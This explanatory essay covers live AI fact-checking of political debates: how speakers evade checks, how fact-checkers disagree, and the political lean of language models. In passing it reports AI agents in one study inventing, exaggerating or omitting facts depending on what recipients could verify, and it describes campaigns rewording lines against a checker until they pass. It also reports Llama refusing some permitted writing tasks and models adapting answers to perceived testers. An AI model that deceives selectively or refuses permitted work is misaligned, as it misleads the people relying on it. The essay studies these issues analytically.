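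Some lies were easier to expose than others. If a manager with no stars claimed three, any card would reveal the lie. If the same manager claimed two, no single card could disprove it, because a set with two stars also contains a blank. One group of managers met a random investor in each of 27 rounds. The other group kept the same investor throughout, so a manager caught lying could lose business later. The table shows the share of liars in each group who told each kind of lie at least once.

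| Kind of lie | New investor each round | Same investor |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to be exposed | 44.1% | 2.8% |
| Exposed two times in three | 62.9% | 13.2% |
| Exposed one time in three | 77.1% | 50.0% |
| Impossible to expose | 85.7% | 97.4% |

The prospect of losing business reduced untrue announcements overall from 50.4% to 30.5%, but it had no detectable effect on how often managers told lies that couldn't be exposed. If politicians behaved similarly, a live checker would reduce the false claims it can test and leave the others in place, and its statistics would show only the improvement.

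People may also be more comfortable evading than lying. *Deceptive Communication* (Alempaki, Burdea and Read, 2021) compared direct lies with silence, pretended ignorance and partial truths, and found that people preferred to evade, most often with partial truths. Even a speaker who never makes a false claim may say less when checking becomes easier. In the model in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026), verifiable claims have to be true, but the speaker chooses how much information to give, and gives less as checking gets easier for the audience.

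Selective precision isn't always harmful, though. In an experiment by Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018), *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, the audience could verify only one of the two parts of a message. When speakers rather than audiences chose which part, audiences were more likely to see the speaker's best evidence and earned about as much. A candidate who gives exact figures for her strongest argument may be hiding a weak one, but she is also giving voters something they can check.

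Speakers could exploit several weaknesses of current systems to pass the check. They could join two true statements with a misleading "because", since software that splits sentences may never test the link. Reyes could say "campaigners tell me that rents have doubled", which is true if any campaigner has told her so. Her staff could also publish the claim on several websites before the debate, and a system that counts passages, as LiveFC does, might treat each copy as independent support.

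A campaign with access to the same checker could test a misleading line against it and reword the line until it passed. Language models could do much of this work. In *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), AI agents wrote persuasive messages about job candidates, insurance claims and used cars to other AI agents, which could verify only some of the details. The writing agents shifted between inventing facts, exaggerating and leaving things out, depending on what the other agents could check. These methods have not been documented in a debate with live AI checking, but they don't require unusual skill.

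### Using the checker as a weapon

Politicians already cite human fact-checks to support their arguments, and a running tally of live verdicts would make this easier. Cole could mix one important falsehood with 19 simple facts about Eastmere's population, streets and budget, then boast that the checker had supported 95% of his statements. Verum Signal's refusal to score candidates reduces this temptation, though Cole could still count the verdicts himself. It would help more if the checker assessed only important claims, because the simple facts would no longer raise his percentage.

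A speaker might also deliberately cause the checker to make a mistake. In an evening debate, Reyes could quote an unemployment figure that the government had published that afternoon. If the software found only last month's figure, it might label her statement "contradicted". She could then hold up the new report and tell viewers to ignore the checker for the rest of the night. She would be right about the error, but viewers who followed her advice would also ignore correct labels on any false claims she made afterwards.

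No one appears to have documented a deliberate attempt of this kind. In Min and Ederer's model, however, if voters disregarded half of all flags after the incident, a checker that caught 80% of lies would be only as useful as one that caught 40%. In the schools example, its effective detection rate would fall from well above the 57% threshold to well below it. A system can make baiting harder by showing the date of its evidence and giving no verdict on figures that may have just changed.

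### True claims that nobody makes

False flags can also stop honest people from speaking. Suppose a true claim is worth *b* to a speaker, the checker wrongly flags a share *f* of true claims, and each flag costs the speaker *C* in embarrassment or lost votes. A speaker who weighs only these things will make the claim if

$$b > fC$$

If a flag would do a speaker ten times as much harm as the claim's benefit to them, *b*, the speaker makes the claim only when the false-flag rate is below 10%. At a rate of 5%, the expected harm is 0.5*b*, so the speaker makes the claim. At 15%, the expected harm is 1.5*b*, so the speaker leaves it out. Some measured false-flag rates are far above 10%.

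The same checker may fail to deter a lie that is valuable to the speaker. If a false claim is worth 5*b* and the checker catches 40% of such claims, the expected penalty is 4*b*, so an unscrupulous speaker will still make the claim. With a false-flag rate of 15%, this checker would deter the modest true claim but not the more valuable false one.

Speakers also differ in how much they lose from a flag, so false flags most deter those who care most about being seen as accurate. A candidate whose supporters distrust the checker might lose only 2*b* from each flag, so a 15% false-flag rate would mean an average loss of 0.3*b* per true claim. A council official with a reputation for accuracy might lose 20*b* from each flag. Even a 6% rate would then mean an average loss of 1.2*b* per true claim, and the official might stay silent.

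Operators can reduce false flags by making the system withhold verdicts more often, but it will then also catch fewer lies. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018), a computer security paper, found that catching more lies encourages honesty more than reducing false alarms does. It also found that deceivers sometimes benefit from accurate detectors. In a debate, the balance may differ because speakers can leave out a true claim. If more caution cut the false-flag rate in the example from 15% to 5% and the detection rate from 40% to 30%, the speaker would make the true claim again. The checker would flag the false claim less often, but the speaker was already making it under the stricter system.

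## Whose standards of truth the checker applies

Two checkers can use accurate figures, make no mistakes and still give opposite verdicts on the same sentence. Each has to decide what the words mean, which sources count and how much evidence is enough. Newsroom editors make these decisions case by case, while developers of automatic systems make most of them in advance, through prompts, thresholds and website lists that viewers rarely see.

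### One claim, two verdicts

In the Eastmere debate, Mayor Cole says, "Workers in this city are better paid than when I took office." He took office in 2022, and prices have risen 12% since then. The statistics office publishes two measures of pay, the average and the median, which is the pay of the middle worker when all are ranked by pay.

| | Average pay | Median pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €30,000 | €26,000 |
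| 2026 | €34,500 | €28,600 |
| Rise before inflation | 15% | 10% |
| Change after inflation | +2.7% | −1.8% |
| Verdict | Supported | Contradicted |

Both settings are reasonable, and Cole's sentence fits either. An economist would use the average to study the city's total income and the median to study a typical worker's income, because a few huge salaries can't pull the median up.

Other decisions can also change the verdict. A checker that ignores inflation will support Cole on both measures. If it uses a price index that rose by only 9%, which some economists may prefer, median pay went up by 0.9% after inflation, and Cole is right. A system that gives a verdict only when both measures agree will abstain, while one with LiveFC's two labels has to choose one of them.

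In LiveFC, the language model could make this choice before the search starts, when it rewrites each sentence to stand alone. If it writes "average pay", every later step will check the average, and viewers will see only "supported". Displaying "Average pay up, typical pay down" would be better because it doesn't hide the choice, though it takes longer to read than one word.

### Which claims and which sources

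Someone also has to decide whether Cole's sentence is worth checking. Editors mostly rely on news judgement, but *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) proposes a more explicit rule. Fact-checkers would ask whether believing a claim would leave people with a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believe it to cause a particular harm, and whether those people have the means and the motivation to act on it.

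Under this rule, a report that names the wrong type of plane in a crash doesn't matter much, because readers still understand what happened. How many people must believe a claim for it to cause harm depends on the harm. One believer was enough for the attack on the Washington restaurant at the centre of the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, but changing an election result takes thousands. The rule came from a study of 250 claims, and fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying it since 2024.

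An explicit rule is easier to challenge than an editor's instinct, since a critic can point to the answer they disagree with. It still depends on a judgement about what matters, because it counts only verifiable injuries as harm, such as damage to health, violence or distorted public policy. A boast that only makes a mayor look good might therefore score low even if voters care about it. The rule would also be hard to apply live, because the second question depends partly on how the audience reacted.

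Balance between parties is another possible standard. Mattozzi and colleagues note that Pagella Politica tries not to concentrate on a single politician or party, and that fact-checkers may sometimes hold off on checking a party to avoid looking biased. Equal coverage does little harm if both sides make false claims equally often, but it hides the difference if one side makes three times as many.

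Most politicians never get fact-checked. Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* found fact-checks of only 47 of 7,386 state legislators and seven of more than 1,400 mayors of cities with at least 30,000 people. These gaps kept Squash out of local debates.

Choosing sources requires similar judgments. The National Press Foundation's *Fact-Checkers Search for Reality* reports on a discussion with Glenn Kessler of the Washington Post and Louis Jacobson of PolitiFact. It recommends hard numbers where they exist and otherwise suggests academic experts or nonpartisan bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses the US budget.

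Relying on experts works less well when there are few of them or they disagree. AEI, a conservative US think tank, criticises a July 2025 FactCheck.org verdict that called Donald Trump's justification for tariffs on European goods misleading. AEI says the verdict rested on one economist's remark and vague references to others. It also objects to "no evidence" verdicts, because nobody can search everything. This objection applies strongly to software like ClaimCheck, which is instructed to label a claim "refuted" when its search finds no evidence. A checker could avoid this problem by listing the places it searched and reporting that it found nothing there.

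Context is harder to include when time is short. Pacific Standard's *Is There a Good Way to Fact-Check Public Figures in Real Time?* describes complaints about an Associated Press check of statements on a budget dispute. Some critics said the check omitted so much, including who had proposed solutions, that it fell short of basic factual analysis.

### The dispute over method

Some scholars think these problems undermine fact-checking as a whole. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and rate predictions before the events have happened. They argued that both habits come from a naive belief that facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation. A fact-checker who believes this will see any politician with a different reading of the facts as a liar. In Eastmere, someone who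 had only ever considered median pay might see Cole as a liar.

In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that the evidence for this critique was poor. Uscinski and Butler had taken examples from outlets that didn't check facts regularly or consistently, and they had not quantified some of their criticisms. In her own study, fact-checkers were highly consistent with each other. She also argued that fact-checking is important as long as politicians engage in unambiguous deception.

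In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, Uscinski (2015) answered that consistency among fact-checkers doesn't prove accuracy, because fact-checkers with the same political bias would also agree. He added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or about the causes of economic and political events. He suggested that what passes for fact-checking might be politics continued through journalism.

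Uscinski is right that agreement alone proves little, since checkers can agree because they share a bias. A vote among three language models also proves little if they learned from much the same text. But shared bias is unlikely to explain agreement about how many libraries a council closed. The critique is strongest for predictions, causes and loosely worded claims, and much weaker for votes, dates and quantities. A live checker could accept most of the critique and still check claims about votes, dates and quantities.

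### How often fact-checkers agree

Fact-checkers can disagree about which claims to check and what verdicts to give, and the evidence on these two kinds of disagreement is very different. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared 11,639 articles from Snopes, a US fact-checking site, with 10,710 from PolitiFact. Software that compared the wording matched only 749 of the Snopes claims (6.4%) to a PolitiFact claim.

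The two sites gave 521 of those 749 claims the same rating. Lee and colleagues then read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes uses more categories | 98 |
| The sites focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims differed in a key detail | 57 |
| Snopes called the claim unproven, PolitiFact called it false | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

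The single contradiction came from different readings of the word "anyone." Ben Carson, a Republican politician, had written that anyone involved in voter fraud should face deportation and lose their citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked the claim that he wanted this for illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and rated the claim mostly true, while PolitiFact thought the word could cover any American and rated the claim mostly false.

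Only one of the 749 pairs was a contradiction, but the 59 that differed in focus also matter. For example, both sites found that members of Congress had not raised their own salaries by 21%. Snopes rated that claim false, while PolitiFact rated it mostly false because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. The sites had the same facts but weighed them differently. Excluding the 57 pairs that weren't really about the same claim, about 9% differed in focus or were contradictory. Most of these differences were mild, and a display with only two labels would hide many of them.

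Timing is a bigger problem for live checking. Snopes called a claim about the rapper DMX and a COVID-19 vaccine unproven, and PolitiFact called it false three days later. A live checker has to work with what is known when the claim is made.

Fact-checkers seem to agree less when politicians choose their words carefully. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that only one in ten statements had been checked by both. The two mostly agreed on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less often on statements rated around "half true" or "mostly false". According to a supplement by Lee and colleagues, Lim's sample covered 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 Post articles about the 2016 presidential candidates, with 77 matching claims. Those matches made up 7% of PolitiFact's list and 24% of the Post's.

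An early draft of Lim's study shows how much the treatment of ratings can affect the result. Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) quotes its summary, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The draft also reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings", which led to some mocking headlines.

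Poynter (2017) pointed out that neither organisation had rated a claim true when the other rated it false. The draft had split each five-point scale in two, so ratings just either side of the split counted as opposites. Amazeen's study, by contrast, had treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same, which makes agreement easier. Some of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from their scoring. LiveFC's score against PolitiFact has the same weakness.

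Fact-checkers' selections overlap more when one of them tries to cover everything. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) examined 513 statements that Trump made as president and that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse. The Post had tried to catalogue all his false and misleading claims, and its database of 30,573 included 77.4% of the 513. The two organisations' severity ratings were only moderately correlated (r = 0.45). For example, the Post gave Trump's statement that he had won awards for environmental protection four Pinocchios, its worst ordinary rating, but PolitiFact called it half true because he had received one for donating land.

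Markowitz and colleagues report nearly complete agreement among fact-checkers on whether statements were true or false. Their main comparison can't fully support this, because the Post's database contained only false and misleading statements. If a statement was missing, the Post might have overlooked it or judged it accurate. Two smaller tests are more convincing. In a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks, Snopes had covered eight of the statements and FactCheck.org 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact about whether a statement was true. The four researchers also checked ten statements themselves without consulting any fact-checkers. All four agreed on eight statements, three agreed on the other two, and their results matched the published verdicts.

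That last test partly answers Uscinski because the researchers consulted other evidence, but ten statements by one politician is a very small sample. Two competent live checkers would probably give compatible verdicts on clear claims. Their viewers could still form different impressions of the debate, because each checker would have chosen different claims.

### Who gets checked

A newsroom's choice of claims can be as lopsided as a software filter's. *Both Judge and Party?* (Louis-Sidois, 2025) studied the six main general-interest fact-checkers in France, all of which belong to media outlets and promise not to take sides. They were less likely to check people and organisations that shared their outlet's politics. When they did check an ally, they were more likely to pick a statement that they found to be correct. Fact-checkers with connections to the government checked the governing party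 less often. These political differences grew before elections. An analysis of US fact-checkers gave similar results.

Viewers can't spot this kind of bias by checking the verdicts one at a time. A broadcaster that used its own fact-checkers for a live display could have the same problem, especially because election debates take place when the differences are largest.

Counting verdicts by party doesn't reveal the direction of a fact-checker's bias. *Why Us and not Them?* (Andreottola and Louis-Sidois, 2025) examines PolitiFact's work from January 2009 to January 2013, when it checked about 2,200 statements by Republicans and 1,200 by Democrats. If "half true" counts as false, PolitiFact rated 69% of the Republican statements false, against 56% of the Democratic ones. Critics see this as bias, while others conclude that Republicans said more false things.

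Their mathematical model complicates both explanations. It assumes that a neutral fact-checker only wants to find falsehoods and that politicians react to scrutiny. The fact-checker concentrates on whichever side makes more false claims, and that side becomes more careful, until claims from both sides are equally likely to be false. In the model, a neutral fact-checker should therefore find equal shares of falsehoods on both sides, even if one side has fewer true facts to offer.

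PolitiFact's figures don't fit that prediction, but they could result from a bias in either direction. A fact-checker who strongly favoured Democrats, and enjoyed confirming their claims as well as exposing false Republican ones, could produce these figures. So could one with a mild preference for catching Democrats, because Democrats would respond by making fewer false claims.

Real politicians may not react this neatly, because a party whose voters distrust PolitiFact has little reason to change what it says. PolitiFact also chooses claims for their importance, not only because they seem false, so the figures alone can't settle the argument.

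### When an algorithm assigns the fact-checks

Google ran into many of these disputes with "reviewed claims", a feature it launched in November 2017. When people searched for certain news publishers, the feature showed fact-checks of claims they had supposedly made. Lurie and Mustafaraj audited it in January 2018 for *'Highly Partisan' and 'Blatantly Wrong'* and found it on the search pages of 59 publishers. Of these, 31 were on the right, 14 on the left, and 14 dealt in conspiracy theories, pseudoscience or fake news.

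The feature displayed 221 fact-checks, including repeats. Of these, 128 (58%) didn't mention the publisher. Lurie and Mustafaraj concluded that Google had used claim matching without disclosing it.

The Daily Caller, a conservative site, reported that Special Counsel Robert Mueller had hired a donor to Hillary Clinton for his investigation of Trump. Google matched the story with a Washington Post fact-check of the claim that Mueller's whole team supported Clinton. The Daily Caller had never made that claim, and the Post confirmed that its fact-check didn't mention the site. The Post did discuss whether such donations threatened the investigation's independence, a question the Daily Caller's story had raised. Whether the match was wrong depends on whether a fact-check has to cover the exact claim or can address the wider argument.

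Another conservative site, The Federalist, had mentioned in one sentence that a woman had accused Bill Clinton of rape while he was at Oxford. Google attached a fact-check about whether Oxford had expelled him over it, which The Federalist had never claimed.

Many publishers called the feature biased against conservatives, partly because left-leaning sites such as Vox and Slate didn't have it. Lurie and Mustafaraj found no evidence that Google had targeted conservatives, and large conservative outlets such as National Review didn't have the feature either. Google said the feature appeared when fact-checkers had covered a large enough share of a publisher's articles. It made no difference whether they had found the claims true or false, so a list of "reviewed claims" could appear beside a publisher whose claims had all been found true, which few readers would have guessed.

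Google had told publishers to take complaints to the fact-checkers, but the Post couldn't explain the match because the Post hadn't made it. Google later blamed a bug and removed the feature. A broadcaster that buys a live system could face the same problem if a candidate demands an explanation that only the software company can give.

### The political lean of language models

A language model adds standards that nobody wrote down. Researchers usually look for them by measuring political opinions. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) ask models how they would vote on real parliamentary motions and compare the answers with the votes of political parties. They place models and parties on the same two-dimensional political map. Their method is more concrete than asking a model whether it is liberal, and it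 works across countries.

Research cited in *Poli-Bias* (2026) suggests that audits of political bias pick up sycophancy, because models adapt their answers to whoever appears to be testing them. Other research, cited in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), describes the bias of ChatGPT and Gemini as dependent on language, so a model could seem neutral in English but lean one way in Spanish. It might also be balanced between two US parties but favour one side in another country's politics, which is a reason for cross-cultural tests such as *Beyond Western Politics* (2025).

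A political lean doesn't necessarily make a model a biased fact-checker. A model whose answers favor higher taxes can still read a pay table correctly. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) tested the connection more directly with Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. In one part of the study, the model wrote passages for or against each claim. These passages led the search to significantly different documents, but the final verdicts stayed stable.

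The experiment also found that Llama often refused to write a passage supporting a claim it treated as harmful, but readily wrote one attacking the same claim. Claims about COVID-19 were especially sensitive, and the model also refused to support some claims about Trump. A live system that uses such passages to guide its search might look harder for evidence against these claims than for evidence supporting them. The stable verdicts are reassuring, but a true claim on a sensitive subject could still get the wrong verdict when little evidence exists.

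Models also differ in how much evidence they require. Without outside sources, Llama answered "not enough evidence" for nearly half the claims, while an earlier study found that ChatGPT 3.5 withheld a verdict on only 1–8%. Changing only the model can therefore change the standard of proof.

Language may matter as much as politics. In the tests on Community Notes claims, GPT-5-nano did much better on financial claims in Japanese than on those in French. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) sets out a way to study the causes. It gives Llama and Qwen deliberately altered evidence, then has two stronger models score their explanations for political, sociocultural and linguistic bias. Linguistic bias means judging evidence by its grammar or dialect instead of its meaning. The scoring models could have the same biases, so the researchers also compare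 the models' scores with a human judge's.

Developers can also introduce a political lean through their choice of sources, as He, Horne and Nevo did with their chatbots. For a live checker, the most useful measurement would be the share of each party's true claims that it wrongly flags. Researchers could also give it the same claims twice, swapping only the speakers' names and parties, and count how many verdicts change.

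### The 2024 debates

American networks had to decide who would correct the candidates in 2024, and they chose differently. At CNN's debate between Trump and Joe Biden in June, moderators Dana Bash and Jake Tapper asked questions and left false statements alone. ABC News reported that this was CNN's own decision and not part of the rules it had agreed with the campaigns. Fact-checkers published these counts:

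| Fact-checker | Trump | Biden |
|---|---|---|
| CNN's Daniel Dale | At least 30 false | At least 9 false |
| PolitiFact | 16 false | 3 false |
| New York Times | 20 false, 21 misleading or lacking context or evidence | 0 false, 11 misleading or lacking context or evidence |
| Associated Press | 11 corrected | 4 corrected |

All four found more problems with Trump's statements than with Biden's, but the size of the gap depends on whose standard you use. Dale's ratio was about three to one and PolitiFact's about five to one, while the New York Times found no false statements by Biden.

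LiveFC's results for the same debate looked much more even, with only about 20% more disputed claims for Trump than for Biden. The smaller gap doesn't show that LiveFC is fairer, because a checker that wrongly flags many true claims by both candidates can make a real difference between them look smaller.

ABC took a different approach in September, when its moderators, David Muir and Linsey Davis, corrected Trump on several claims, including one that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. They didn't correct Kamala Harris, and Trump's supporters accused them of taking sides. At the vice-presidential debate in October, CBS left corrections to the candidates and showed an on-screen code linking to its journalists' fact-checks. When moderator Margaret Brennan added that many Haitian migrants in Springfield had legal status, JD Vance objected that the rules didn't allow fact-checking,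 so CBS's policy still left room to argue about what counted as a correction.

The case for CNN's policy is that candidates should challenge each other and voters should judge the result. An opponent has studied the subject and has a strong incentive to expose falsehoods. A moderator who challenges a candidate's claims becomes part of the contest, and has only seconds to decide which ones to challenge. One CNN executive compared the moderators to referees whom nobody discusses the next day. Batra argues more broadly in *Truth isn't the answer to 'fake news'* that democracy and journalism need good arguments rather than truth.

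Biden's performance showed the weakness of relying on an opponent to correct false claims. He disputed Trump's statements at least ten times, but often without details, as when he said "every single one" of Trump's statements about veterans was a lie. Viewers expect candidates to call each other liars, so they learn little from a bare denial. Time limits also favour the person making false claims. If a false claim takes five seconds to make and 30 seconds to correct, a candidate with two minutes can correct four of them and say nothing else. Neither candidate will correct a falsehood that helps them both.

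Adair said it was extraordinarily hard for moderators to correct candidates while keeping a conversation going. But he thought complete silence went too far, for example when Trump claimed that Democrats supported killing live babies. It seems a sensible middle course for moderators to correct a few serious claims that fact-checkers have already settled, because fact-checkers agree most on these and moderators can prepare the wording. Cole's pay claim would be a poor choice for correction, because Reyes can argue for the median herself.

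### Who could set the standard

Moderators are only one option, and each possible judge has a different weakness.

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcaster | One editorial team answers for the policy | The outlet's politics may affect selection |
| Moderators | They can ask speakers what they meant | They have seconds to decide and may seem to take sides |
| Platform | The same rules can cover every user | The owner may have a stake in the dispute |
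| Model's developer | The same settings can cover every event | An update can change the standard unnoticed |
| Cross-party panel | Both sides have a say | It is slow, and either side may block a verdict |
| Each viewer | Nobody imposes a standard | People may choose a checker that agrees with them |

Batra describes X as a closed loop because Elon Musk's company runs both the site where claims spread and Grok, which checks them. In the summer of 2024, Grok gave users false information that ballot deadlines had passed in nine states. Five secretaries of state complained to Musk, and the claim spread for more than a week before X corrected it.

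A cross-party panel has the best chance of winning trust. Community Notes tries to win it in a similar way, by requiring support from people who usually disagree. The panel would work better before a debate than during one. It could agree to report both average and median pay, to use a particular price index and to count a mayor's term from the day he took office. This wouldn't delay the verdicts, and the two sides would choose definitions before they knew exactly which claims those definitions would hurt. Where they couldn't agree, the display could show both results.

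Viewers could still choose how much to see, or turn the display off. Letting them choose the sources is riskier, because supporters of Cole and supporters of Reyes could then see opposite labels while watching the same debate.

### What the remedies can fix

Showing sources helps most with disputes over definitions. A viewer who sees "median pay, statistics office, 2022–2026" knows which measure the checker used and can object to it. But few people will open a report during a debate, and they may not notice small design features. *Combatting rumors around the French election* (2023) found that readers ignored an icon identifying the type of misinformation. The checker therefore has to put the crucial definition in the verdict itself.

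A system's stated confidence does not cover doubt about which standard to apply. A system might be 95% sure that median pay fell, even if the median is the wrong measure to use. Confidence figures are also useful only if they match results, so that about 80% of the verdicts marked "80% confident" are right.

A right of reply requires someone who can change the verdict, as the confusion over Google's feature showed. Giving candidates extra speaking time after each flag would reward those who dispute everything, and the 2016 experiment suggests that a denial can partly undo a fact-check. A written reply beside the verdict, followed by a quick ruling from an editor, would not take speaking time from the opponent.

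Published error logs let outsiders see whether mistakes fall more heavily on one side. Verum Signal's correction notes are a good start, but a log that depends on complaints will mostly contain errors that hurt people who complain. An outside team should also recheck a random sample of verdicts and of claims that the system ignored. There is some precedent for outside review in a project at the news site RealClearPolitics that analysed the work of six American fact-checkers (Poynter, 2018).

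Flagging a claim only when several independent checkers agree reduces false flags, but it also misses more false claims. Suppose two checkers each wrongly flag 10% of true claims and catch 80% of false ones. If their errors are independent and both must agree, false flags fall to 1% of true claims, and the share of false claims caught falls to 64%. False flags will fall much less if the checkers use the same search engine or the same model, because they will share many of the same errors.

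Adding more checkers may not make a verdict more persuasive. First Draft's *CrossCheck France* describes how 37 newsrooms in France and Britain worked together on online rumours before the 2017 French presidential election. In later studies of the project's articles, showing one, four or seven newsroom logos made no difference to how well the fact-check worked.

Independent checkers are also getting harder to find. According to Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026), three-quarters of the more than 100 fact-checkers in an international survey said they were financially vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had cut staff the year before. Many depend on money from the platforms, which makes them less independent of companies that might themselves judge what is true. A broadcaster that wants a second opinion on its live verdicts may have to pay for it.
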